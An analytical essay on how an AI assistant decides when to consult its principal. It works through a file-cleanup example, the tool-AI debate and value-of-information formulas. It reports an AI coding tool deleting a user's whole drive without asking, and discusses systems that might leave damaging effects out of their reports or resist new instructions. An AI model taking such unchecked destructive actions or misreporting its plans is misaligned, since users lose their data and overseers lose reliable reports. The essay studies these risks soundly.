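# Why deciding when to ask the principal already requires modeling their values

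## The choice between asking and acting

Anyone who works on another person's behalf must repeatedly decide whether to check with that person or carry on. A builder who finds rot behind a wall faces this decision, and AI assistants now face it many times within a single long computer task. It can be argued that an assistant must already have some idea of what the person would mind in order to know when to check. If so, requiring it to check before doing anything the person might mind would not make it safe without anyone having to teach it what people value.

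Economists call the person on whose behalf someone acts the *principal*. Their principal-agent framework deals with delegation to an agent who may have other aims and often knows things the principal does not. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the framework to AI and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also uses the term, and distinguishes several principals: the company itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Disagreement among principals creates further problems, but deciding when to ask is a problem even with only one principal.

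Suppose Dana's laptop is nearly full. She tells her assistant, an AI system with access to all her files, to free up some space, then leaves to make lunch. The job takes six thousand deletions, moves and overwrites. Most involve things Dana has never heard of, such as browser caches and the logs of programs she no longer uses. Some involve her photographs, which she has in two sets, one with captions she typed herself. One involves an eleven-gigabyte phone backup, untouched for six years, that holds the only voice messages she has from her late father. Judged by size and age, the backup is the best candidate for deletion on the disk.

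### Asking about everything, asking about nothing

An assistant *escalates* an action when it asks the principal before taking it. A *silent action* is one it takes without escalating. Dana's assistant could escalate all six thousand steps, but at ten seconds a question, that would take her nearly seventeen hours. She would be reviewing the disk file by file herself, with the assistant only carrying out the deletions. The *cost of asking* is the time and attention a question takes from the principal, plus the delay it causes. Here it exceeds the value of the help.

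The default permissions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, required the user's approval for every file write and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant that users could not start a large task and walk away, and some developers turned the checks off altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people had some involvement in 87% of AI systems' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the number of steps grows.

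Constant questions also make the answers less reliable. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure proves little by itself. But the company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them caught it. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures about its own product to justify doing away with the prompts, and testers in a practice environment had less to lose than Dana has. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because it was equally artificial throughout. By her four-thousandth question, Dana would very likely approve the phone backup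 without considering it.

Dana is no better off if the assistant never escalates a decision to her. In 2025, Google's programming tool Antigravity deleted the contents of a user's entire drive. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, the user had asked it only to clear a project's cache, and the tool, running in what Google calls Turbo mode, issued a command against the whole drive. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) also reports that the tool did not ask before deleting, but it describes the user as a photographer rather than a developer, and the request as one to delete a folder. In both accounts, the tool made a mistake in carrying out an instruction, not in judging the user's interests, but asking first would still have given the user a chance to stop it. Even if an assistant never made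 such mistakes, Dana could object that it had decided which set of photographs to keep without giving her a say.

A sensible assistant would bundle its questions so that Dana has far fewer to answer. It might ask once about four thousand cache files and once about "old backups, 11 GB". But whether the voice messages survive then depends on whether the description of the bundle mentions them, and somebody or something has to choose what the description mentions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this difficulty around 2012 as an objection to machines that report the effects of their plans.

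The assistant's *escalation policy* is whatever determines which things it asks about, such as a list of commands, a trained neural network, or a rule to ask every ten minutes. A policy can err by producing a *missed question*, when the assistant silently does something the principal would have wanted to be asked about, or a *needless question*, when it asks about something the principal would rather not have heard about. Anthropic describes the same problem in its account of how it trains its models, observing that an agent can resolve many gaps in its plan by looking things up, while others are matters of preference or intent "that only the user can settle", and that the model has to recognise which is which.

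It is hard to judge how well current systems choose when to ask, because counting their questions doesn't show whether users wanted to be asked. Anthropic found in half a million sessions that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stops on its own, the most common reason (35% of stops) is to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 11% of stops are requests for approval before an action. Anthropic warns that the model may be stopping at the wrong moments.

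### Intent alignment and value alignment

The appeal of consultation rests on a distinction between two meanings of an "aligned" AI system. Paul Christiano, a researcher who did much to establish the field's vocabulary, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system has *intent alignment* if it "is trying to do what you want it to do". When he gave this definition in 2018, he stressed that it concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned in this sense if it bought them because it believed the person wanted apples.

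*Value alignment* requires more than intent alignment. A value-aligned assistant shares its principal's values, or knows them so fully that the principal could leave it to act on them alone. There are also positions in between. The forum post *What term do people use for the definition of alignment* describes four things the word might mean, depending on whether the AI intends or achieves a goal, and whether that goal is what a person wants the AI to do or what the person truly wants. The difference matters for deciding when to ask because an assistant can be intent-aligned without knowing its principal's values.

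An assistant that doesn't know what its principal wants can ask. Dana's assistant may be entirely willing to do as she wishes but have no idea which photographs she prefers. If it asks her, it will still do the right thing, and it doesn't need to know her preferences before then. On this view, designers have to give the assistant that willingness and a habit of checking, but they can skip the long and contentious work of telling a machine what is good.

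Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, makes about the clearest case for this approach. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) Herd wants a system whose central goal is to do what its principal means and to check. Such a system would learn what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than what the principal wants in any deep sense. His model for it is a good employee. When this employee is first given a report to prepare, they repeat back which report it is, where the information will come from and when it will be ready. If told to set up a European division, they show the boss the options before committing to a plan. Even when they are quite certain that the boss longs for a vacation, they ask before arranging a month's cover.

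Much of this attractive picture survives criticism, but an employee who knows to ask about the vacation is already predicting what the boss would mind. Herd says such employees realise the boss would probably dislike having the decision made for them. That concerns control over the decision rather than the merits of a holiday, but it is still a fact about the boss's preferences. Herd also recommends instructing the system to check before it does anything "consequential", so Dana's assistant would need to know whether that includes an eleven-gigabyte backup that nobody has opened for six years. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd finds the approach harder than he first thought, though still probably easier than full value alignment. He lists four problems, including a system that resists new instructions in order to finish the old ones and the difficulty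 of establishing who the principal is, but he doesn't list how the system would identify what to check.

### The argument

The suspicion that something has slipped back in can be put as an argument in five steps.

1. The assistant cannot ask the principal about every action.
2. So it escalates some actions and takes the others silently.
3. A good selection tracks what the principal would care about.
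4. To track what the principal would care about, the assistant needs a *value model*, that is, something in it that predicts what the principal would want, mind or find important.
5. So good consultation presupposes the very thing that it promised to replace.

The first step is that an assistant on a large job can't ask about everything. If Dana had wanted only three files deleted, it could have asked about all three. It follows that the assistant must select what to ask about, which is the second step. This claims very little, since tossing a coin over each file would also be a selection. The third step is that a good selection picks out the files the principal would care about losing. An alternative standard is harm, whether or not the principal would care about it, and this has some merit where other people's interests are at stake. On a private laptop the two standards give much the same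 result, since losing the backup harms Dana because of what those messages mean to her.

Most of the disagreement falls on the fourth step. A smoke alarm tracks something that the occupants of a house care about very much, but it contains no model of them. Its designers knew that householders worry about fires but not steam, and they built it accordingly, though making toast can still set it off. Perhaps an escalation policy could work the same way.

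An assistant can predict that Dana would want a say about the photographs without knowing which set she would keep. Knowing that a matter is important to someone takes less than knowing how they would decide it, and far less than knowing everything they value. A defender of consultation can therefore grant that the assistant needs some value model but reply that a rough one will do, because an assistant that can ask for clarification can recover from errors that one acting alone could not. The five steps do not establish how rough the model can be.

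While explaining his definition of alignment in 2018, Christiano granted that deciding when to ask requires modeling the principal's values. He wrote that an aligned assistant would also try to do what its principal wants when finding out the principal's preferences. It should decide whether to ask about apples or oranges from its best guesses about how important the decision is to the principal, how confident it is in its current guess, and how annoying the question would be. Decision theorists combine these considerations in a formula for the value of a question. All three draw on a value model, because importance and annoyance are facts about the principal and the confidence is in a guess about the principal. Christiano added that the assistant can also misjudge when it is all right to interrupt, and so fail to ask a question that it would have done better to ask.

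Christiano offered all this to clarify intent alignment, and under his definition it is no objection to the idea. An assistant that deletes the voice messages because it wrongly thought Dana would not want to be bothered has made a mistake of knowledge and remains aligned. This distinction makes little difference to Dana, but it matters to people who design such systems, because systems may gain the missing knowledge as they improve, while there is no similar reason to expect bad motives to improve. Someone who holds Christiano's view can therefore accept all five steps without giving it up. The argument does count against the idea that an assistant could do without a value model by asking.

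### Three readings

How serious the threat is depends on what "presupposes" means in the argument's last step, and people who make the argument can mean very different things by the word.

On the *weak reading*, one can describe every escalation policy as if it weighed outcomes in a certain way. For example, an observer could describe an assistant that asks about every hundredth file as attaching enormous importance to files 100, 200, 300 and so on. If this reading is true, it shows that the language of values can describe any behaviour, which is no reason to build a value model into an assistant.

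The *middle reading* says that a good escalation policy contains someone's judgment of what matters, though perhaps only its designer's. A smoke alarm fits this reading, and so does Claude Code's newer permission system. Anthropic says the system's classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The company chose those categories in advance for all its users. Similarly, the maker of Dana's assistant might ship it with a rule to ask before deleting any photograph, letter or phone backup. The rule would save her father's messages even though the assistant knew nothing about Dana or her father. If the middle reading is true, a system that consults people still depends on value judgments, but a person may be able to make them once, in advance, so that the assistant doesn't have to learn them.

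On the *strong reading*, the assistant must predict, in each new case, what this principal would care about. Suppose Dana had copied the messages out of the backup years ago, into a folder called "temp_export". The maker's rule does not cover that folder, and a rule for everyone that covered all such folders would subject most users to needless questions. The assistant has a chance of stopping to ask only if it has some grasp of what Dana in particular would hate to lose. If the strong reading is true, consultation cannot replace *value inference*, which is learning a value model from what the principal says, does or approves, because the assistant's questions will be only as good as its model of the person it is asking.

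## Deciding which consequences are worth mentioning

Before an assistant can judge whether to ask about an action, it needs some description of what the action would do. For example, deleting Dana's phone backup would free eleven gigabytes, shorten the next virus scan, change the date on the backup's folder, and erase the only recordings of her father's voice. It would have countless other effects too, but only the loss of the recordings gives Dana a reason to want a say. If the description leaves out that loss, the assistant won't estimate how much it matters to her.

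### A machine that only reports

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that very capable AI systems could lay out plans and leave people to carry them out. He called such a system a *tool AI*. The proposal was part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, and the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

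In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity P, given a body of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises its calculation in a form the user can follow, including the recommended action, the intermediate outcomes that action would probably cause, and other actions that would also produce a high P. Karnofsky argued that most existing software keeps calculating separate from acting, so programmers can choose which second step to write. He also saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, because neither of its steps is an instruction to bring about a high value of P.

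Even a tool AI, which takes no actions itself, needs an escalation policy, because the choice of what to ask about becomes a choice of what to put in the summary of a plan. Suppose Dana's assistant only handed her a plan for her disk. The plan has six thousand steps, so she relies on the summary: "Remove temporary files, duplicate photographs and obsolete backups." She may well approve it, and she will then have agreed to lose the voice messages without being told about them.

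Stuart Armstrong made much the same complaint in *Tools versus agents* (2012). Karnofsky's proposal sounds safe if the machine offers a choice between "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases". Armstrong pointed out that efficient plans won't be labelled that way. They will consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, or perhaps only of a sequence of commands to type. People choosing between them depend on the machine's summaries, so he concluded that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem". A good summary has to be accurate without swamping the reader in irrelevant detail, and what is irrelevant depends on what the reader cares about. If the designers write down objective criteria and forget, for example, that people value their autonomy, the summary won't make a plan look worse for sacrificing it.

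### The grandmother's music

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, published a long reply to Karnofsky in the same year. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of program, ending with an instruction to report the best action. Yudkowsky objected that the sketch left four components unexplained: one that understands what the user wants, one that predicts what actions will do, one that searches for a good plan, and one that explains the plan to the user. He tried to define the last component more exactly, as bringing the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences into line with reality. To do that, the machine would have to judge which consequences are relevant.

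He described that work in a later comment beneath his reply, while discussing whether people could simply question such a machine about its plans. The question "What is the effect on X?", he wrote, really means "What are the effects I care about on X?" In his first example, there are two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, and only one of them destroys her music collection. In his second, a machine offers to free up large amounts of computer storage, but its plan is to overwrite everyone's music. If the machine doesn't know that people value music, why would it mention the music in either case?

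The storage case is closer to Dana's and more awkward. In the burning house, losing the music is a by-product of the rescue, and a machine that compared the two plans would at least detect a difference between them. The storage plan frees space by deleting the music. "Frees a large amount of space" is an accurate description of that plan, and for a machine given only the goal, it omits nothing. Similarly, freeing Dana's eleven gigabytes and losing the backup are the same event.

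Yudkowsky also stated the general requirement. A language for describing effects should not put two outcomes under one description if people would value them very differently. In symbols, let *d*(*s*) be the description that the assistant gives of an outcome *s*, and *U*(*s*) how good that outcome is for the principal. Then for any two outcomes *s* and *t*:

if *d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*), then |*U*(*s*) − *U*(*t*)| must be small.

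Dana's photographs show how easily a sensible description breaks this rule. She has two sets of the same pictures, and only one has her captions. An assistant that compares only the images will report "Removed one of two identical sets of photographs" whichever set it deletes. Deleting the set without captions only frees some space, but deleting the other also destroys the captions she spent evenings typing.

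The vertical bars in the formula mean that only the size of the difference counts, whichever outcome is better. To describe the deletion properly, the assistant therefore needs to know only that Dana would care which set she keeps, not which one she would prefer. But the formula still contains *U*, and an incomplete description can satisfy it only if the assistant is right about which differences are small.

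Dana cannot supply all the missing values herself by choosing what to ask about. If she asks, "What will this do to my photographs?", the assistant must still decide whether to mention effects on their captions, file names, resolution, order or the dates on which the computer last opened them. She can also ask only about things she has in mind. If she has forgotten that the voice messages are in the old phone backup, she won't think to ask about them.

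### Reporting everything, or everything of one kind

Reporting every effect avoids having to judge which ones matter, but it gives a person too much to review. A complete description satisfies the formula without any knowledge of Dana, because no two outcomes have the same complete description. Yudkowsky granted that a detailed enough description would include every change anyone cares about, but it would also include a huge number of others, and the listener would "be there forever". He later used a computer's memory as an example. An operating system constantly assigns and releases small pieces of memory. A person can understand any one of these events, but they happen too fast to watch, so someone who wants to see only the significant ones needs a program to determine which those are.

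A more promising rule is to report every change of a certain type. The machine in the storage case could report all changes to files, which would include the music. Yudkowsky asked whether it should then report changes to its own internal files. Presumably it should not, but the rule includes them, and whoever adds the exception has judged that people don't care about them.

A simple rule for which changes to report needs many exceptions on Dana's laptop. If the assistant reports changes to all files, its own notes and logs fill the report. If it reports only changes to Dana's files and leaves out those that belong to programs, it will also leave out changes to her captions, which many photo programs keep in a database of their own, in a folder she has never opened. A rule that covers only deletions would let the assistant save space by reducing every photograph to a quarter of its resolution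 without reporting it.

The assistant also has to choose a level of detail. In a folder listing, the backup is one file with a meaningless name. One level down, it holds contacts, settings, application data and messages. A report detailed enough to mention the voice messages would also list thousands of scraps of data left by applications Dana has forgotten. At the lowest level, the deletion is barely visible, since on most systems deleting a file at first changes little more than an entry in the disk's index. Losing her father's voice may alter less of the disk than updating a weather application. Dana would want the assistant to describe the backup in more detail than the browser cache, because the backup is the only one whose contents she cares about.

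The *assistant* doesn't necessarily have to make these judgments. Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that software developers had repeatedly solved such problems. Google Maps doesn't think as he does, and its raw calculations would mean nothing to him, but its display shows him what he needs to choose a route. This is fair, and it supports the middle reading, on which the designer may make the value judgments in a good system. People at Google decided that drivers care about time, distance and traffic. The map doesn't warn Dana that the fastest route passes the hospital where her father died, and few drivers would want warnings of that kind.

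Yudkowsky mentioned software that doesn't report its plans at all. A computer reassigns its memory without the user's permission, and a car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval. He meant to show that most software doesn't naturally report its plans to people. But his examples also show that engineers have decided in advance, quite successfully, that certain effects aren't worth anyone's attention.

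Another participant in the discussion pointed out that this success depends on the task being narrow, since programmers can work out beforehand how to explain a route. A system that makes plans of every kind must itself work out what would be useful to show, which requires some notion of "useful". The formula gives another reason to doubt that a fixed scheme could cover everything. A single way of describing outcomes for a million users must distinguish any two outcomes that differ greatly in the eyes of *any* of those users. One user cares about captions, another about the order of her playlists, and a third about the timestamps on some files because he is in a lawsuit. A scheme that satisfies them all would give each of them a report mostly about what matters to other people.

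### GPT-3 as a filter

In 2012 a machine that knew what people care about was a distant prospect, and Yudkowsky's questions about the music sounded rhetorical. Ten years later Christiano argued that they had an answer. He was responding to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), a forum post in which Soares and Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), defended the Institute's record of predictions. They wrote that they too would have expected GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, to give approved answers to simple word problems about ethics. They had never thought that the difficulty of alignment lay there.

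Christiano partly agreed, but he quoted the passage about the grandmother's music and objected that it made sense only if an AI system weak enough to be safe would have trouble predicting which consequences are important to people, or explaining those consequences to them. GPT-3 already seemed to him to understand what people care about well enough, so a weak language model could be used as a filter. Another system, possibly a far stronger one, would produce the plan and predict its consequences, and the weak model would pick out the consequences people would want to hear about.

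Soares first replied that GPT-3 could not do a certain kind of reasoning about the consequences people care about, and that the shallower kind it could do did not refute Yudkowsky's point. Christiano answered that the example concerned which of two changes people care about, the loss of a music collection or a change to the machine's own files, and that this takes no deep reasoning. Soares then conceded that GPT-3 could solve problems like the one about the grandmother, and said he expected AI systems to learn a pretty good concept of what people want "without a ton of trouble". He had read the example, "perhaps ahistorically", as being about how hard it is to specify exactly what one wants.

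Christiano has the stronger case on the history. In his comment, Yudkowsky asks whether the AI *knows* that music is valuable, and he describes a large problem of understanding the human's utility function, the function *U* that ranks outcomes by how much the person values them. Language models have made that problem much smaller than it looked in 2012, and GPT-3 is now an old and weak example.

Christiano's filter is itself a value model, however, because it works by predicting what people would find important. He was disputing how hard such a model is to obtain. He therefore accepts the fourth step of the argument about asking, that the assistant needs something that predicts what the principal would care about, but gives designers much less reason to worry about it. Those who hoped that consultation would spare them from teaching a machine about human values may find that it has already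 learned much about them from training on human writing.

A language model like GPT-3 mostly learns the values of people in general. It could infer that a grandmother would miss her music because most people would miss theirs. This goes further than the designer's fixed list because the model can apply its knowledge to cases that no designer foresaw, but it falls short of the strong reading, which requires a prediction about this particular principal. A general model will flag photographs and letters on anyone's laptop. Whether it flags a folder called "temp_export" depends on whether it looks inside and finds evidence that the voice belongs to Dana's father and that he is dead. Another participant in the 2022 exchange added that a model trained to imitate what people write will represent every side of every moral dispute, so even its picture of people in general may not be consistent.

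Christiano offered his view of GPT-3 as an impression and reported no test of it. The music cases are also easier than most real ones because the story has already named the music. Anyone told that a plan will either destroy a music collection or alter some internal files can say which matters, but Dana's assistant starts with a directory listing in which nothing is labeled "father's voice". A fair test would give a model long plans in which a few damaging effects lie among thousands of harmless ones, and would compare what it flagged with what the files' owners said they wanted to know. A filter also can't flag an effect that the planning system has left off its list. If the planner predicts only that the plan will delete one large, old file, even the best filter has only that description to judge by.

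### Knowing, caring and plans that nobody can follow

A system that can tell which effects people care about may still not report them. Christiano agreed that one version of Yudkowsky's worry was serious, and he thought the problem lay in training. Designers need a *loss function*, the score that training pushes a system to improve, that rewards reporting what people would want to know. He thought Yudkowsky's comment was about ability and said little about this problem. The same distinction came up again in arguments about GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett describes MIRI as claiming that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them.

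Armstrong had already shown how a plausible score could go wrong. If the machine counts a summary as good whenever people in the future would agree that it was good, it might favour a plan that kills everybody, under the summary "cure all humans", or one that alters people's minds until they agree. A milder version of the problem can arise without a superhuman machine. If Dana rates her assistant's reports and never learns about the voice messages, she may give full marks to the report that omitted them. Armstrong argued that people can't solve the problem by having the machine list several possible summaries and picking the best, because they don't know what is being summarised. He accepted that they could train the machine on toy problems and make spot checks, but he thought this a weak safeguard for plans that affect the whole future.

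Spot checks are much more useful to Dana than that. She can open twenty of the files on the list and see whether the descriptions match. Her plan is long, but she could understand any single step in it. Soares conceded least about plans that people can't understand at any step. Yudkowsky had described the difficulty in 2012. The true explanation for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted.

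Soares said he meant the kind of understanding of consequences needed to fully automate programming and engineering. He doubted that a system could identify the fix for a bug that depends on the subtle behaviour of a large codebase before it was close to doing the core work of programming itself. AI systems now program far better than they did in 2022, so this threshold is less reassuring than it was. Another commenter's example holds up better. A machine that recommends a tax policy and explains its costs and benefits would have to filter a great deal of information, and most of the reasoning behind its choice might be impossible to put into sentences.

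Much of what could go wrong with the tax policy has little to do with values. A filter may correctly model that people mind losing their jobs and still fail to mention unemployment, because the planner did not foresee it. Christiano made a related point, that a language model can explain the consequences of its plans to the extent that it understands them itself. Knowing what people care about becomes the difficulty again when the machine predicts ten thousand consequences, most of them in terms no voter has ever used, and must decide which ones a voter would recognise as losses. This is Dana's caption problem on a larger scale, except that nobody can open the file to look.

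Christiano and Soares did not settle whether skill at the easy cases is evidence about the hard ones. Christiano argued that it must be, because if someone predicts that powerful systems will make plans whose consequences they can't explain, every existing system that *can* explain its plans is evidence against the prediction. He complained that nothing seemed able to count against Soares's view "until the end of days". He proposed a more definite test based on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and that chooses excellent moves but can't say what they are for. If Soares was right, it should be fundamentally hard to train a similar system that explains the consequences of its moves, and Christiano asked whether Soares would stand by that prediction. Soares accepted that each advance in language models was evidence against his view, but only slight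 evidence, because he had never claimed to know where the advances would stop.

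## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

Suppose Dana's assistant has a fair description of what deleting the phone backup would do. It can delete the backup silently, ask her first, or leave the file alone. The last option is easy to forget, but it means the assistant doesn't have to act when asking is too much trouble.

Let *U* be what the deletion is worth to Dana compared with leaving the file alone. It is positive if she would be glad of the space and negative if she would regret the loss. The assistant doesn't know *U*, but it has some idea of the possible values and how likely each one is, so it can calculate an average, written E[*U*], in which likelier values count for more. Let *c* be the cost of asking. On average, the options are worth:

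- deleting silently: E[*U*]
- doing nothing: 0
- asking, if Dana answers correctly: E[max(*U*, 0)] − *c*

The expression max(*U*, 0) means the larger of *U* and 0. If *U* is positive, Dana says yes and gets *U*. If it is negative, she says no, the file stays, and she gets 0. The assistant has to average over these cases because it doesn't know which answer she will give.

If it can't ask, the best it can do is choose the better of the first two options, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The value of asking is therefore

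E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0) − *c*.

The first term is the expected value to Dana if the deletion goes ahead only when she wants it. The second is the expected value to her if the assistant guesses. The first is never smaller than the second, because a correct answer can't make the choice worse. The third term is the burden of getting the answer. The assistant should ask when the total is positive.

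### Dana's backup

We can measure gains and losses in questions, so that *c* = 1. Suppose deleting the backup is worth 10 if Dana doesn't mind, meaning she would answer up to ten questions to free up the space. The assistant thinks there is a 2% chance she does mind. The table compares three sizes of loss if she does.

| Dana's loss if she minds | Delete silently | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
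| 20 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 500 | −0.2 | 8.8 | 0 |

In the first row, deleting the file without asking is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4. Asking is worth 0.98 × 10 − 1 = 8.8, because Dana says no in the other 2% of cases and loses only the time. The assistant should delete the file without asking, since the question would prevent an average loss of only 0.4 and take up time that Dana values at 1. In the last row, deleting without asking is worth 9.8 − 10 = −0.2, so the assistant should certainly ask. The file's size, age, contents and other facts are the same in every row, so the answer changes only because Dana cares more about losing it.

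The formula is simpler when deleting without asking is better than doing nothing. If *p* is the chance that Dana minds and *L* is what she would then lose, the value of asking is *pL* − *c*. With *p* at 2%, asking breaks even when *L* is 50 times *c*. The formula roughly expresses the considerations that Christiano listed for the apples and oranges.

Once the loss exceeds 490, silent deletion becomes worse than doing nothing, and the value of asking stays at 8.8 however large the loss gets. An assistant that can't ask will then leave the file alone, so the benefit of asking is that Dana can free up the eleven gigabytes if she wants to. The assistant therefore doesn't need to know whether she would lose 500 or 50,000, but it does need to know whether she would lose more or less than 50.

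### Howard's clairvoyant and Horvitz's thresholds

The American decision analyst Ronald Howard gave a classic account of this calculation in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, which appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). The idea is slightly older. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a 1959 version by Robert Schlaifer, which measures the value of information as an expected gain in money.

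Howard objected to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication to decisions. Shannon measured information by probabilities alone. If losing all one's money on the stock market is as likely as having whale steak for supper, news of either carries the same amount of information by his measure. Howard argued that no one can judge how important an uncertainty is from such a measure, because it leaves out the consequences.

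The objection applies to an assistant that asks about whatever it is least sure of. Suppose it has no idea whether Dana prefers folders named by month or by number. By Shannon's measure, her answer would carry one bit of information, while her answer about the backup, where there is a 2% chance she objects, would carry about a seventh of a bit. But the folder names hardly matter, so the question about the backup may be worth far more even though it is less informative.

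Instead of using Shannon's measure, Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity. The offer is worth the decision-maker's expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it. His example was a company bidding for a contract. Its own costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. Without help, the company should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own costs would add only 1/96 to that, but knowing the rival bid would add another 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide, but knowing the rival bid lets the company control whether it wins. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the separate gains combined, so one can't always value questions separately.

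Howard's company knew that it wanted profit but was uncertain about the world. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied the same mathematics to uncertainty about what a person wants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, his 1999 paper, described LookOut, a program that examined the email a user had open and could offer to schedule an appointment. A classifier that Horvitz initially trained on about a thousand messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. The program then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking.

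Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome, such as opening the calendar for someone who didn't want it, and calculated how good each option was at every probability that the user wanted the action. This produced two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, act above the upper one, and ask in between.

Dana's numbers give thresholds of the same kind. If the chance that she wants the deletion is below 10%, asking isn't worth the trouble and the assistant should leave the file alone. The upper threshold, above which it should delete the file without asking, depends on her possible loss. It is 95% for a loss of 20 and 99.8% for a loss of 500. The chance is 98%, so the assistant should delete the file if the loss is 20 and ask if it is 500.

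### Facts about the world and facts about Dana

Each input to the formula combines facts about the world with facts about Dana. The benefit of 10 depends on how full the disk is and what she wants the space for. The 2% depends partly on whether the recordings exist elsewhere. If the assistant found a second copy, it could lower its estimate without learning anything new about her. But it also has to judge whether she would mind if there were no other copy. The loss of 20 or 500 depends on how much she would miss the recordings, which the assistant can't measure directly by inspecting the disk.

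A question that takes about ten seconds to read and answer bothers Dana very little while she is waiting for a kettle to boil, but much more while she is on the phone with her mother. Horvitz treated this burden as something to learn about the user. LookOut's unwanted help did more harm when the user was concentrating on something else, so the program required a higher probability that the user wanted help before offering it. Horvitz also timed how long people spent on a message before they wanted the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. It could build a separate timing model for each user by monitoring them as they worked.

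Recent systems built on language models also have to be given values or infer them. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model estimate how likely each possible intention is and ask only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for asking. One of their tests combined an animal-guessing game with medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best-tuned rule that kept asking until the model was confident enough. The method, which they call parameter-free, needs no tuned confidence threshold, but the researchers still had to set the penalty and decide that a correct diagnosis was worth 10 and a correct animal 1. In another test, which involved choosing flights, the system had to work out some of these values itself by inferring a traveller's preferences from five earlier choices.

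*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a human operator knows some of the facts that a plan depends on. For each fact, a solver calculates how much worse the plan could turn out if that fact stayed unknown, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. This is possible because every task comes with a mathematical definition of a good plan, which Dana doesn't have for her laptop.

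*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to what Dana would need. A language model makes several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It scores possible actions against each guess, predicts how the user might answer a question, and estimates how much better it could act with the answer. The user can set the penalties for asking, but the model estimates the benefits in each new case.

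This system satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences on a set of household tasks, against 44% for an existing model trained specifically to ask for clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often calculated that a question would add nothing. The users were language models with assigned preferences, so the results don't show how well the system would estimate what a family recording means to Dana.

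### What a fixed threshold implies

A simple rule, such as "ask when the chance of objection exceeds 1%", does not avoid these estimates. In the simplified formula, a question becomes worth asking when *pL* = *c*, so a threshold of *p* = 1% implies that *L* = 100*c*. An assistant that follows the rule therefore treats every objection as a hundred times as bad for the principal as a question, whether she has lost an old train timetable or a recording of her father's voice.

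For Dana, this produces errors in both directions. The assistant will ask about a file with a 2% chance of a loss of 20, although asking is itself a loss of 1 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.4. It will also delete a file with a 0.5% chance of a loss of 500 without asking, although a question would prevent an expected loss of 2.5.

The same arithmetic works for any fixed threshold. LookOut users could set its two thresholds directly instead of assigning values to outcomes, and Horvitz observed that thresholds chosen this way "imply a deeper implicitly assumed expected-utility model". This supports the weak reading, because even a rule that includes no losses can be described as if it were based on them.

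Such a description shows very little about the assistant or its maker. The threshold fixes only the ratio between the loss and the burden of a question, so values of 1,000 and 10 would fit equally well. The maker may have chosen 1% because it was a round number, without thinking about losses. An observer can still calculate the ratio of 100 to 1, but can't conclude from it that the assistant contains an estimate of how much Dana would mind.

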